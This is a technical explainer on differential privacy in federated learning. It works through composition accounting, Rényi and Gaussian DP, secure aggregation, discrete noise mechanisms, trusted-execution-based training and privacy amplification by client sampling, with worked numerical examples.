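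Balle and Wang's σ is the smallest possible for Gaussian noise, but other noise distributions can give the same privacy with less noise. *Mind the Gap* (2026) builds noise from a mixture of several Gaussians, some centred away from zero at distances that depend on the sensitivity. At large ε, this mixture adds substantially less noise than the analytic Gaussian mechanism and comes close to the theoretical optimum. The construction is for queries that return a single number, whereas federated learning releases vectors with millions of coordinates over many rounds, and Gaussian noise is much easier to analyse in that setting.

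### Adding up ε and δ over rounds

In training, the server releases a noisy sum in every round, and each model depends on the sums released before it. But given the sums that the observer has already seen, every other client starts the next round from the same model whether or not Ana's phone ever took part, so the next sum again differs by at most Δ. The total privacy loss is therefore the sum of the losses in the rounds that the phone joined. The other rounds add nothing, because the phone's data affects them only through sums that are already released.

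Adding up the ε's and δ's of all rounds always gives a valid privacy guarantee. In the running example, z = 1 and a client joins 10 rounds on average. For a total δ of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, each round gets a δ of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The exact condition then gives ε = 5.6 per round, or ε = 56 after 10 rounds.

This assumes that the loss takes its maximum value in every round. Usually some losses are high and others are low or even negative, and they partly cancel. Advanced composition uses this fact. If one round is ε₀-differentially private, its loss lies between −ε₀ and ε₀, and its mean is much smaller than ε₀ when ε₀ is small. The lecture notes *Advanced Composition (Part II), Gaussian mechanism* list several bounds on this mean, including ε₀²/2. Over k rounds the mean grows in proportion to k, but random fluctuations around it grow only in proportion to √k. This leads to

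ε = kε₀²/2 + ε₀ · √(2k ln(1/δ′)),

where δ′ is an additional allowance for failure. If each round also has its own δ₀, the total is kδ₀ + δ′.

For 10,000 rounds with ε₀ = 0.01 and δ′ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 5.5, so the total ε is about 6, compared with 100 from adding up ε₀ over all rounds.

However, advanced composition does not help in the running example, because ε₀ = 5.6 per round is far too large. The tightest bound on the mean privacy loss in the lecture notes is ε₀ · tanh(ε₀/2), which is 5.57 for ε₀ = 5.6. The bound for ten rounds is nearly 56, before allowing for fluctuations. But the mean loss of a round with z = 1 is only 0.5. Summarising the round as "ε = 5.6, δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸" loses this information, because another mechanism with the same ε and δ could have a loss close to 5.6 almost every time.

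Summarizing the loss by ε and δ also leaves out the fact that Gaussian noise fails gradually. Bun, Dwork and colleagues (2018) point out that when the loss exceeds ε, it is most likely still below 2ε. The probability of a loss above kε falls like δ raised to a power proportional to k². A general theorem must allow for the worst case whenever the loss exceeds ε, so over many rounds it requires more noise in each round than is needed. A better method tracks the loss in more detail across rounds and converts it to ε and δ only at the end.

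### Rényi differential privacy

One such description uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If P and Q are the distributions of the output with and without Ana's phone, the Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E[e^((α−1)L)],

where L is the privacy loss and the average E is over outputs from P. For α close to 1, this is the mean loss. Larger values of α give more weight to rare, large losses. A mechanism satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy, or RDP, if this divergence is at most ρ for every adjacent pair of datasets, in both directions.

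For Gaussian noise, L is normal with mean η and variance 2η. The average of e^(sL) for such a variable is e^(sη + s²η). Setting s = α − 1 gives an exponent of (α − 1)αη, and dividing by α − 1 leaves

D_α = αη = α/(2z²).

The privacy losses of separate rounds add, so their exponential moments multiply and the logarithms of those moments add. After T rounds with the same noise multiplier z, the Rényi divergence of order α is at most αT/(2z²) for every α.

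The conversion to ε and δ again bounds the probability that the total loss exceeds ε. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average. Applied to e^((α−1)L), it shows that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most e^((α−1)(ρ−ε)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the rule in *Great but Manageable Expectations* (2019):

ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

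Any α gives a valid ε, so the accountant tries many and reports the smallest result. In the running example with T = 10, z = 1 and δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, ρ is 5α and ln(1/δ) is 15.2. Order 2 gives ε = 10 + 15.2 = 25.2, and order 5 gives 25 + 3.8 = 28.8. The best order is about 2.74, which gives 22.4. In general, the best choice of α gives

ε = T/(2z²) + √(2T ln(1/δ))/z.

This has the same form as the advanced composition formula, with 1/z in place of ε₀. But it uses the Gaussian's true mean privacy loss, so it still gives useful results when a single round has an ε of 5.6.

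Some of the remaining slack comes from Markov's inequality, and some from counting the full probability of a large privacy loss, as the classical proof does. A sharper conversion that privacy accountants now use reduces the total to 21.4.

### Gaussian differential privacy

The other description treats an attacker as someone running a statistical test on the output to decide whether Ana's phone took part. The attacker can raise a false alarm when the phone stayed out, or miss it when it took part. Lowering one error rate raises the other, and stronger privacy forces both to be higher.

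A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if this test is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean μ, both with variance 1. In symbols, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of a must have a miss rate of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ).

*Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) adopts the definition from Dong and colleagues because it describes the Gaussian mechanism exactly. After division by σ, one noisy sum has variance 1 in every coordinate and a mean that shifts by up to Δ/σ = 1/z, so μ = 1/z. At z = 1, an attacker who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate misses at least 74% of the time.

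Combining rounds is simple geometry. After T rounds, the attacker has T independent pieces of evidence, each of which shifts by up to 1/z if Ana's phone took part. Put together, they form one longer vector, and by Pythagoras its mean shifts by up to √T/z. Hence

μ = √T/z.

T rounds with noise multiplier z give exactly the same guarantee as one round with noise multiplier z/√T. To keep the guarantee fixed over four times as many rounds, the server has to double the noise. Zhao and colleagues show that if the noise varies, with multiplier z_i in round i, the single equivalent multiplier z* satisfies 1/z*² = 1/z₁² + … + 1/z_T². Andrew and colleagues used the same rule to account for the privacy loss from both the noisy updates and the noisy clipping bits.

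Since the whole run is equivalent to one Gaussian release, Balle and Wang's condition converts μ to ε and δ without any loss. With μ in place of Δ/σ, it becomes

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

The same geometry makes the per-parameter guarantee in the vehicle study weak for a whole upload. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each parameter has μ = 1/3.73 = 0.27. If all 10,000 parameters of a model can change at once, the guarantee for the upload is μ = √10,000 × 0.27 = 27. Salehi and colleagues therefore derive a separate guarantee for the complete upload, for an extension of their one-bit scheme.

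### The running example when participation is public

Suppose a server publishes a schedule in which every client joins exactly 10 of the 10,000 rounds, with the same clipping, noise multiplier of 1 and δ of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ as before. Then μ = √10 ≈ 3.16, and the exact conversion gives ε ≈ 20.3.

| Method | ε after 10 known rounds |
|---|---|
| Adding ε and δ | 56 |
| RDP, standard conversion | 22.4 |
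| RDP, sharper conversion | 21.4 |
| Gaussian differential privacy | 20.3 |

An ε of 20.3 allows Ana's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 650 million, which is no protection in practice. The value of μ implies that an attacker who thinks it equally likely that Ana's phone followed its schedule or stayed out can guess correctly 94% of the time, compared with 69% after a single round. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the attacker misses 6.5% of the time. These figures are for the worst case, in which the attacker knows every other client's update and Ana's updates always have the full length S.

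If the server instead chooses clients at random and reveals its choices, some clients get weaker privacy because the number of rounds each client joins varies around 10. The busiest of the million clients joins about 28 rounds, which gives it μ = 5.3 and an ε of about 40. A client that joined all 10,000 rounds would have μ = 100 and an ε of about 5,500.

The server could add more noise to reach ε = 1. At the same δ, one round needs z = 4.5, and 10 known rounds need √10 times as much, or z = 14.2. The noise on the average update would then have a standard deviation of 0.014S in every coordinate, compared with 0.001S in the original example. Drawing four times as many clients per round from the same million would cut the noise on the average by half instead of three quarters, because each client would join four times as many rounds and the noise multiplier would have to double.

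McMahan and colleagues reported an ε of 1.39 for the same noise. That value holds only if these choices stay secret, and computing it requires a separate analysis of the Gaussian mechanism with random sampling.

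## Who adds the noise: the server, each client, or all clients together

The calculations so far assume a trusted server, which sees every client's update and adds noise to their sum. This arrangement, called central privacy, protects Ana against everyone who sees only the model, but not against the server's operator or an intruder, who can read her update before the noise is added. Clients that do not want to trust the server can add noise themselves, and the loss of accuracy depends on how much each of them adds.

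### One round with 1,000 clients

Suppose 1,000 clients take part in a round, with clipping norm S and a noise multiplier of z = 1. A trusted server adds noise with standard deviation S to every coordinate of the sum.

In local privacy, each client adds noise with standard deviation S to its own update before sending it. Because the variances of independent noise add, the noise in the sum of 1,000 updates has standard deviation √1,000 · S ≈ 32S. The noise on the average update is 0.032S, compared with 0.001S when noise of that size is added only once, to the sum. In the Reddit experiment, with S = 15 and 5,000 users per round, local noise on the average would have been 15/√5,000 ≈ 0.21, far above the roughly 0.012 that the model tolerated.

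Larger rounds help less than they do with a trusted server, because the noise in the averaged update falls only with the square root of the number of clients. Reducing it to 0.001S would take a million clients per round, which in the running example means the whole population taking part in all 10,000 rounds.

In distributed privacy, each client adds only a share of the noise, with variance S²/1,000 and standard deviation 0.032S. The sum of the shares has standard deviation S, the same as with a trusted server. But Ana's message has little protection from anyone who reads it on its own, because its noise multiplier is 0.032, which gives an ε of about 660 at δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

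The table gives the privacy of one round as the parameter μ of Gaussian differential privacy, where smaller values are better.

| Placement | Noise each client adds | Noise on the sum | μ against someone who reads one message | μ against someone who sees only the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | S | no limit | 1 |
| Local | S | 32S | 1 | 0.032 |
| Distributed | 0.032S | S | 32 | 1 |

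The μ values in the table compare Ana's update with a blank one, because adding or removing a client is a poor comparison when the attacker can see who sent a message. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) compares datasets in which one person's contribution is replaced by another, because its attacker controls the inputs and already knows who took part. Under replacement, every μ in the table doubles.

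### Privacy against the server and against outsiders

With local noise, a training run has one privacy guarantee against the server and another against outsiders. The server sees each client's message with that client's noise, while an outsider sees only the aggregate, where the noise of all clients together protects each client's contribution. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* works this out for record-level privacy over a whole run. If each of m clients adds enough noise for a guarantee of μ against the server, the guarantee against outsiders is μ/√m. With 100 hospitals and μ = 1 against the server, the guarantee against outsiders is μ = 0.1.

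The factor √m holds only if the server weights clients in proportion to their number of records, a condition missing from the paper's statement of the result. If the server gave all the weight to one hospital, the other hospitals' noise would drop out of the average, and that hospital's patients would be no better protected against an outsider than against the server. For accuracy, the paper recommends giving large clients more than proportional weight, so records at the largest clients get somewhat less protection than stated.

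The stronger requirement also costs accuracy. For a model with d parameters and N records in total, the expected squared error is roughly

d/N + m·d²/(μ²N²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second comes from the noise. If the clients could trust the server, the second term would lack the factor m. A matching lower bound shows that no federated method can avoid this factor, under assumptions that include a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

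By this formula, the noise increases the error less when a few large clients hold the records than when many small ones do. With 100,000 records, 10 parameters and μ = 1, the increase is about 0.1% for ten hospitals and about 10% for 1,000 small practices.

### How secure aggregation hides single messages

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' messages and nothing else. In the usual form, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask that the server does not know. One client adds the mask to its message and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

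Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 9 and calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits.

| Client | Value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | +62, +88 | 53 |
| Ben | 5 | −62, +17 | 60 |
| Cleo | 9 | −88, −17 | 4 |

The messages add up to 117, which is 17 modulo 100, the sum of the three values. Each mask is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, so each message is too, whatever the client's value. This masking works only with a fixed range of whole numbers, because no random mask can be spread evenly over all possible numbers. Without the modulus, a very large message would suggest a large value.

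The sum still needs noise, but with secure aggregation each client needs to add only a small share of it to protect against the server. This protection weakens if an attacker can run many fake clients (a Sybil attack). If 999 of the 1,000 clients are fake, the attacker can subtract their messages from the sum and is left with Ana's update and her small share of the noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) lists Sybil attacks and difficulty in scaling among the weaknesses of this kind of cryptography. Bell-Clark and colleagues write that it matches the accuracy of central privacy for sums but not for harder problems.

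### Fitting updates and noise into whole numbers

Model updates are lists of fractions, and ordinary Gaussian noise can take any value. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, designed a procedure that fits both into modular arithmetic. Each client does the following:

1. It clips its update to length S and measures it in steps of a fixed grid.
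2. It applies a random rotation, the same for all clients, which spreads the update's length evenly so that no single coordinate is very large.
3. It rounds each coordinate at random to a neighbouring whole number. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 with probability 70%, which is correct on average.
4. It adds noise from the discrete Gaussian, a version of the bell curve that takes only whole-number values.
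5. It reduces every coordinate modulo a fixed number and passes the result to secure aggregation.

The server then undoes the rotation and the scaling.

Rounding can make an update longer, which raises the sensitivity. Suppose the model has 2²⁰ parameters (about a million) and S is 5,000 grid steps. In the worst case, rounding lengthens an update from 5,000 steps to 6,024, and the noise would have to be 20% larger. To limit the increase, the client repeats the random rounding until the length falls below a set maximum, chosen so that a few tries are usually enough. In this example the maximum is about 5,027 steps, so the noise has to be only 0.5% larger.

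Finer grid steps reduce rounding error, but the sums become larger numbers and may exceed the range. A sum that exceeds the range wraps around, so a large positive value becomes a large negative one. This hurts accuracy but not privacy, because wrapping only post-processes a sum that is already noisy. Kairouz and colleagues choose the steps so that the range extends two to four standard deviations of the sum on either side of zero. For 1,000 clients and the grid above, a range of 2¹⁶ covers four standard deviations even if all the updates point in the same direction. Each client then sends 16 bits per parameter, half of the standard 32.

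### Adding up discrete noise

The sum of two ordinary Gaussian variables is Gaussian, but the sum of two discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian. Some earlier schemes ignored this. Others had all clients generate the same noise from a shared secret, so a single curious client could remove it.

Kairouz and colleagues instead bounded the difference. If each of n clients adds noise with a standard deviation of σ grid steps, the probability of any outcome differs from that under a true discrete Gaussian by a factor of at most e^x, where

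x = 5(n − 1) · e^(−π²σ²).

For 1,000 clients and σ² = 3, x is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The discrepancy applies to every coordinate, so it has to be this small for a model with a million parameters. In the example above, each client's share of the noise is about 158 steps, and the discrepancy is far smaller. But at σ² = 0.25, x is over 400 and the bound is useless.

Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, remove the discrepancy by using Skellam noise. A Skellam variable is the difference between two independent Poisson counts with the same mean. Independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count, so independent Skellam variables add up to another Skellam variable. If each of m clients adds independent Skellam noise with variance V/m, the total noise is Skellam with variance exactly V.

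Skellam noise is slightly less private than Gaussian noise of the same variance. With sensitivity Δ, its Rényi divergence of order α exceeds the Gaussian's αΔ²/(2V) by at most

((2α − 1)Δ² + 6Δ₁)/(4V²),

where Δ₁ is the largest possible change in the sum when the changes in all coordinates are added up without their signs. For the million-parameter example at order 3, the Gaussian part is 1.5 and the additional term is about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

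With grids this fine, Skellam and discrete Gaussian noise are practically interchangeable. Skellam noise has an advantage when clients can send only a few bits per number and each adds very little noise, for example when many phones jointly estimate a quantile. It is also easier to implement safely, since standard software can generate Poisson counts. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a naive program for discrete Gaussian noise can cause severe privacy errors.

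### Accuracy in the experiments

Both teams compared their methods with continuous Gaussian noise added by a trusted server. Kairouz and colleagues trained a model of about a million parameters to recognise handwriting, using 100 of 3,400 writers in each of 1,500 rounds. Given enough bits, the discrete Gaussian matched the trusted server, except for a slight gap at ε = 3 with the widest margin against wrap-around. Kairouz and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to a looser calculation of the privacy loss for their own method. Using too few bits did much more damage. In predicting tags for Stack Overflow posts, 12-bit runs converged only at the weak guarantee of ε = 15.

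For next-word prediction with 1,000 users per round and 18 bits per parameter, discrete and continuous noise again performed equally well. A noise multiplier of about 0.5 gave ε ≈ 10, and a multiplier of about 0.3 gave ε ≈ 234. Kairouz and colleagues used a multiplier of about 0.07 to reach a target accuracy of 25.2%, which makes ε even higher. Shared noise can therefore perform as well as noise added by a trusted server, but it has the same trade-off between accuracy and privacy. Agarwal and colleagues found that Skellam noise performed as well as both discrete and continuous Gaussian noise on handwriting, Shakespeare's plays and next-word prediction.

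The reported values of ε do not hold against the server, because it knows which users joined each round. If the runs with 1,000 users per round lasted 1,600 rounds, like the smaller runs, each of the 342,477 users joined 4.7 rounds on average. For a user who joined about that many rounds, a noise multiplier of 0.5 then gives an ε of about 29 against the server, instead of the reported 10.

Rounding can also supply the noise. In *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (Shiu and Ling, 2026), each client shares random numbers with the server and uses them to round its gradient so that the rounding error is exactly Gaussian. This compresses the gradient and adds noise in one step, and test accuracy was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points higher than with several common baselines. But the server knows the random numbers, so it can narrow each gradient down to a small region. Shiu and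 Ling assume a trusted server and protect clients only from each other and from outsiders, even though the noise is generated on the client's device.

### Clients that drop out

If a phone loses its connection during a round, some of the masks no longer cancel. In common versions of secure aggregation, clients share pieces of their secret keys with one another beforehand, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks.

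If 30% of the 1,000 clients drop out, their shares of the noise are missing from the sum. The noise variance is then only 70% of what was planned, and the noise multiplier falls from 1 to √0.7 ≈ 0.84. If half drop out, it falls to 0.71. The server can add the missing shares before it publishes the model, which restores the guarantee against outsiders but not against the server, because the server can subtract any noise it added.

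Clients can prepare for dropouts by adding more noise from the start. If each of 1,000 clients adds enough noise for 700 to reach the target, the guarantee still holds when 30% drop out, but the noise is 20% larger than necessary when nobody does. The extra noise also helps when clients collude with the server and reveal their noise, since the guarantee of Kairouz and colleagues depends only on the noise from trustworthy clients.

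### Servers that outsiders can check

Distributed noise limits what the server learns, but phone owners still cannot check the software the server runs. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a review by Google researchers, lists verifying the server's privacy guarantee as one of the main open problems. Google addresses this with trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor. They are designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading their memory, and they can prove to others which program they are running.

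Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the system that Google now uses to train models for its Android keyboard, Gboard. Google Research announced it on 2 October 2026 in a post with the same title. It works as follows:

1. The phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in a trusted execution environment. It checks that a public log lists the key service's software and a policy naming the programs that may process the data.
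2. The phone encrypts its training data and uploads it, without computing a model update.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to trusted environments that run a program named in the policy.
4. That program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the noisy results.

Outsiders can read the program in the public log and check how it adds noise. If a machine fails, the program can resume only from a point after its last published result. Without this rule, an operator could rerun the same round many times and average out the noise.

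The system adds noise centrally again, but relies on hardware and public code instead of trust in the operator. It also gives up the original principle that raw data never leaves the phone. Google researchers had already proposed in 2024 to define federated learning by its privacy principles, including the client's control over which programs may use its data, rather than by where computation happens.

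In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English language model from the new system performed about as well as the existing model on measures such as typing speed. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months. Daly and colleagues state the privacy loss as zCDP, a single number ρ that bounds the Rényi divergence of every order α by αρ. The new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing one. At the δ of the running example, these values correspond to an ε of about 3.2 and 6.0, respectively.

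Much of the improvement came from better scheduling. Once the uploads are on the server, the program can space out each device's contributions as widely as possible. For a 5,000-round model, a device contributed at most 3 times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the old system, it could contribute up to 8 times, as few as 561 rounds apart. For the same privacy, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54. This reduction depends on using noise that is correlated across rounds, for which the spacing matters. The new system also reached more people. For a Japanese model, it used all 17.8 million uploads it had collected in about six days, whereas the old system used data from 8.5 million devices over 38 days.

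The guarantee now depends on the hardware. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes the properties of an earlier application of the same approach as "subject to the correctness of" the trusted execution environments. Bell-Clark and colleagues, all Google employees, show how an insider could get around the noise without breaking the encryption. In their example, a query counts app users by app and operating system, and the insider submits fake data for five Android groups, which is combined with one real person's data. In an early version of the software, the insider could learn about that person from the length of the encrypted intermediate result, which was 190 bytes if the person belonged to one of the five groups and 217 bytes if the person used Reddit on an iPhone.

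Google now pads these messages to a random length calibrated with differential privacy. Bell-Clark and colleagues also propose a defence against an insider who watches how much memory the program uses. They list four other channels as open research problems, including message timing and memory access patterns. Their attacks target counting queries, not model training, but they consider some of these leaks inevitable in any system that spreads its work over several of today's trusted environments.

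Model size is another limit. Google has so far used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, and larger ones may need graphics processors (GPUs). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that only the newest platforms, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell B200, offer full protection across the main processor and the GPU. It proposes a way to verify private training on older GPUs with a modest slowdown. The alternative, a cryptographic proof that the server trained correctly, requires more computation with every additional parameter and training step.

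Google's operator can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain, so Daly and colleagues cannot count random selection as extra protection. They suggest either shuffling the uploads verifiably or having the program request more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them. With either change, the same noise would give a stronger guarantee.

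## Why a secret random choice of clients strengthens the guarantee

In the running example, a client that joins 10 publicly known rounds ends up with ε ≈ 20, whereas McMahan and colleagues reported 1.39 for the same noise. The difference comes from the server's random choice of clients. Ana's phone stays out of most rounds, and the results of those rounds reveal nothing about her. Even when her phone takes part, an observer who does not know this must allow for a 99.9% chance that it stayed out.

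Researchers call this gain amplification by sampling. According to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), the computer scientist Adam Smith first stated it explicitly in a 2009 blog post, although earlier work had used it implicitly.

### The amplification lemma

Let M be a procedure that takes a group of clients, sums their clipped updates and adds noise. Suppose M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy under adding or removing one client. The server now draws the group at random, including each client independently with probability q, and runs M on it. The draw and M together satisfy (ε′, δ′)-differential privacy with

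ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

The proof compares two populations that are identical except that one lacks Ana's phone. Take any set O of possible outputs.

1. Let a be the probability that the output falls in O when the population lacks Ana's phone. This is an average over all the groups the server might draw.
2. If the population contains her phone, the server draws it with probability q. When it does not, the group consists of other clients, drawn exactly as before, and the probability is still a. When it does, call the probability b. The overall probability is the mixture (1 − q)a + qb.
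3. For any particular group of other clients, M's own guarantee limits what adding Ana's phone can do. The server draws the others in the same way whether or not it draws her phone, so the limit also holds on average: b ≤ e^ε·a + δ.
4. Substituting this into the mixture gives (1 − q)a + q(e^ε·a + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·a + qδ.

The definition also requires a bound in the other direction. M's guarantee gives b ≥ e^(−ε)(a − δ). By the same substitution, Ana's phone can lower the probability by a factor of at most 1/(1 − q + q·e^(−ε)), apart from the δ term, and this factor is never more than e^ε′.

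With ε = 1 and q = 0.001, e^ε′ is 1 + 0.001 × 1.718 = 1.001718, so ε′ is about 0.0017, and δ is a thousand times smaller. In the earlier example, Ana's phone could raise the chance of an outcome from 1% to 2.7%. If the server draws her phone with probability 0.001, the chance can rise only to 1.0017% or fall only to 0.9994%.

No tighter bound holds for every M. Suppose M outputs whether Ana is in the sampled group and is right with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 73%, which makes its ε exactly 1. If she is not in the population, M outputs "yes" 26.894% of the time. If she is in the population and the server draws her with probability 0.001, M outputs "yes" 26.940% of the time. The ratio is 1.0017, the maximum the lemma allows.

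The thousandfold reduction in ε holds only when ε is small. At ε = 10, sampling with q = 0.001 gives ε′ = 3.1, because for large ε sampling subtracts only about ln(1/q), here 6.9. In the running example, one round has ε = 5.6 at δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which the lemma reduces to 0.24. Advanced composition over 10,000 such rounds then gives a total above 400, far worse than the 20 for public participation. Getting the reported 1.39 requires tight bounds that analyse the Gaussian noise and the sampling together.

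### What the proof assumes

The lemma depends on five premises:

1. The server draws clients independently, and each client's chance is known and at most q.
2. The observer does not learn who took part.
3. The server makes a new draw for every round.
4. M keeps its guarantee for every group the server might draw, whatever its size.
5. The adjacency relation for which M is private fits the way the server draws.

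Each premise can be tested on a single round with ε = 1 and q = 0.001, where the lemma promises 0.0017.

Suppose most phones have a 0.001 chance of being chosen, but Ana's is always on its charger and has a chance of 0.1. Her ε′ is ln(1 + 0.1 × 1.718) ≈ 0.16, about 90 times that of most clients. The chances need not be equal, but a single ε′ that covers all clients has to be calculated from the largest chance. The server's operator cannot compute it without knowing that chance.

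Even when every client has a 0.001 chance of being chosen, the lemma fails if the draws depend on one another. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* gives the extreme case, in which the server takes every client with probability q and none otherwise. The sum of a million updates usually stands out from the noise, so an observer can tell which happened. In a full round, only the noise protects Ana, and her ε is 1. The proof breaks down because the other clients are present exactly when she is. A server that picks one of 1,000 cities and takes every phone in it comes close to this extreme case. If the new model suddenly predicts the street names of Ana's city, the observer knows that her phone took part.

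Secrecy matters as much as randomness. Suppose someone watching Ana's home network sees her phone contact the training server during round 57. To this observer, the chance that she took part is 1, and the formula gives ε′ = ln(1 + 1.718) = 1. If the traffic could equally well have been a photo backup, the chance is 0.5 and ε′ is 0.62. The relevant q is therefore the chance that she took part, given everything else the observer knows. A leaked participation log that lists her also raises q to 1, even years later.

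Publishing the list of participants is even worse if adjacency means adding or removing a client. Ana's name appears on the list with probability 0.001 if she belongs to the population and with probability 0 if she does not. No finite ε can bound the ratio of these probabilities, so δ would have to be at least 0.001.

To test the third premise, suppose the server draws one group and keeps it for 10 rounds. If each round has ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the 10 rounds have ε = 10 for anyone in the group, and the single draw reduces this to 3.1. With a new draw for every round, the total is at most 10 × 0.0017 = 0.017. The total is higher for a fixed group because every round adds evidence about whether Ana is in it, whereas with new draws the result of one round gives no information about who is in the next.

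The size of the group can also reveal whether someone took part. Suppose the server averages over the actual number of participants and adds noise of S divided by that number. With 1,001 participants instead of 1,000, the noise is 0.1% smaller. In a model with ten million parameters, an observer who knows the other participants' updates can measure the noise level to within about 0.02%, which is enough to detect the extra participant. M is then not private for this group, and the lemma does not apply. An observer who does not know the group learns only its size, which already varies by about 30 because clients are chosen at random, but a guarantee against that observer needs its own proof. DP-FedAvg avoids the problem by using a fixed denominator.

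### Three ways to draw a sample

The fifth premise fails if the server always draws exactly 1,000 clients but its engineers calibrate the noise for adding or removing one client. When Ana's phone is in the group, it takes the place of another phone, so the sum can change by 2S instead of S. Noise that gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a change of S gives ε of about 2.2 for a change of 2S. The random draw reduces this to ε′ = 0.0076, which is more than four times the expected 0.0017.

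Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, derived the correct bound for each common sampling scheme. The formula ε′ = ln(1 + η(e^ε − 1)) holds for all of them, but η and the new δ depend on the scheme.

| Scheme | Adjacency | Factor η | New δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson: each client independently with probability q | Add or remove | q | qδ |
| Fixed size, without replacement: m different clients out of n | Replace | m/n | (m/n)·δ |
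| With replacement: m separate draws from all n clients | Replace | 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m | Σ Pr[k times]·δ_k |

Sampling with replacement can pick the same client twice, and its update then counts double. The factor η is the chance of picking a given client at least once. In the last column, Pr[k times] is the chance of picking that client exactly k times, and δ_k is the δ that M reaches at the same ε when k entries change at once. The sum runs from k = 1 to m.

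For 1,000 draws from a million clients, η is 0.0009995, almost equal to q = 0.001, but the bound on δ changes more. With a noise multiplier of 4.5, M has ε = 1 at δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The chance of drawing a given client twice is only 5 in 10 million, but δ₂ is about 0.003, so the sum is 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, seven times qδ. This bound has to hold for any kind of noise. Calculating the probabilities directly for Gaussian noise gives a δ only about 2% above qδ.

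Balle and colleagues also show that Poisson sampling is hard to combine with the replacement relation. A group that contains Ana has one more member than the same group without her, and replacement only relates groups of equal size. Their bound for this case adds up terms for every possible group size, and they call it cumbersome. An engineer can instead apply the add-or-remove guarantee twice, which gives ε′ = 0.0034. Sampling a fixed number of clients without replacement conflicts with the add-or-remove relation, because the population size is then secret and the server cannot promise that the population contains m clients.

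### Drawing clients and drawing records

A server can randomly sample clients, and a client can randomly sample records from its own data. Both kinds of sampling can strengthen a privacy guarantee, but they protect against different people.

When the server draws the clients, it knows whether Ana's phone took part, but other clients and people who see only the finished model do not. The random draw therefore strengthens the privacy guarantee for everything on her phone against those clients and people, but not against the server.

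When a hospital randomly draws 100 of its 10,000 patient records for a round, the server does not know which ones it used. If the hospital adds the noise before sending its update, the draw strengthens each patient's guarantee even against the server. It does not strengthen the guarantee for the hospital as a whole, because the hospital sends an update of length up to S whichever records it draws. Balle and colleagues mention a related use on personal devices. Apple's iOS and Google's Chrome collected data with fixed privacy parameters, and submitting only a random sample of the data would strengthen the guarantee without changing those parameters.

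Girgis, Data and colleagues (2020), in *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning*, combine the two draws. The server picks k of m clients, and each of them picks s of its r records, so each record is used with probability ks/(mr). With a million clients holding 100 records each, 1,000 clients per round and one record per client, that probability is 1 in 100,000. The lemma does not apply directly, because not every set of ks records is equally likely. If the server does not pick Ana's phone, all s of its records are missing, so a sample with her record and the closest sample without it can differ in s records instead of one. They prove the full gain for s = 1, and for larger s only when every client takes part. They leave the other cases open.

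### Papers that quote the lemma for sampling with replacement

Many federated learning papers take the lemma from earlier work, and the formula does not always match the sampling scheme. *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) states the lemma for sampling with replacement, but the factor n/N, for n out of N data points, and the new δ of qδ belong to sampling without replacement. The paper later describes selecting each client independently with probability q, which is Poisson sampling, and calls this "with replacement" too. The formula is correct for independent selection, so only the name is wrong there.

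An engineer who took the name literally would build a different scheme. With a thousand draws from a million clients and Gaussian noise, the effect on δ would be the 2% calculated above, but it could be much larger in a small network. If a server makes five draws with replacement from ten hospitals, each hospital has an 8% chance of being drawn at least twice.

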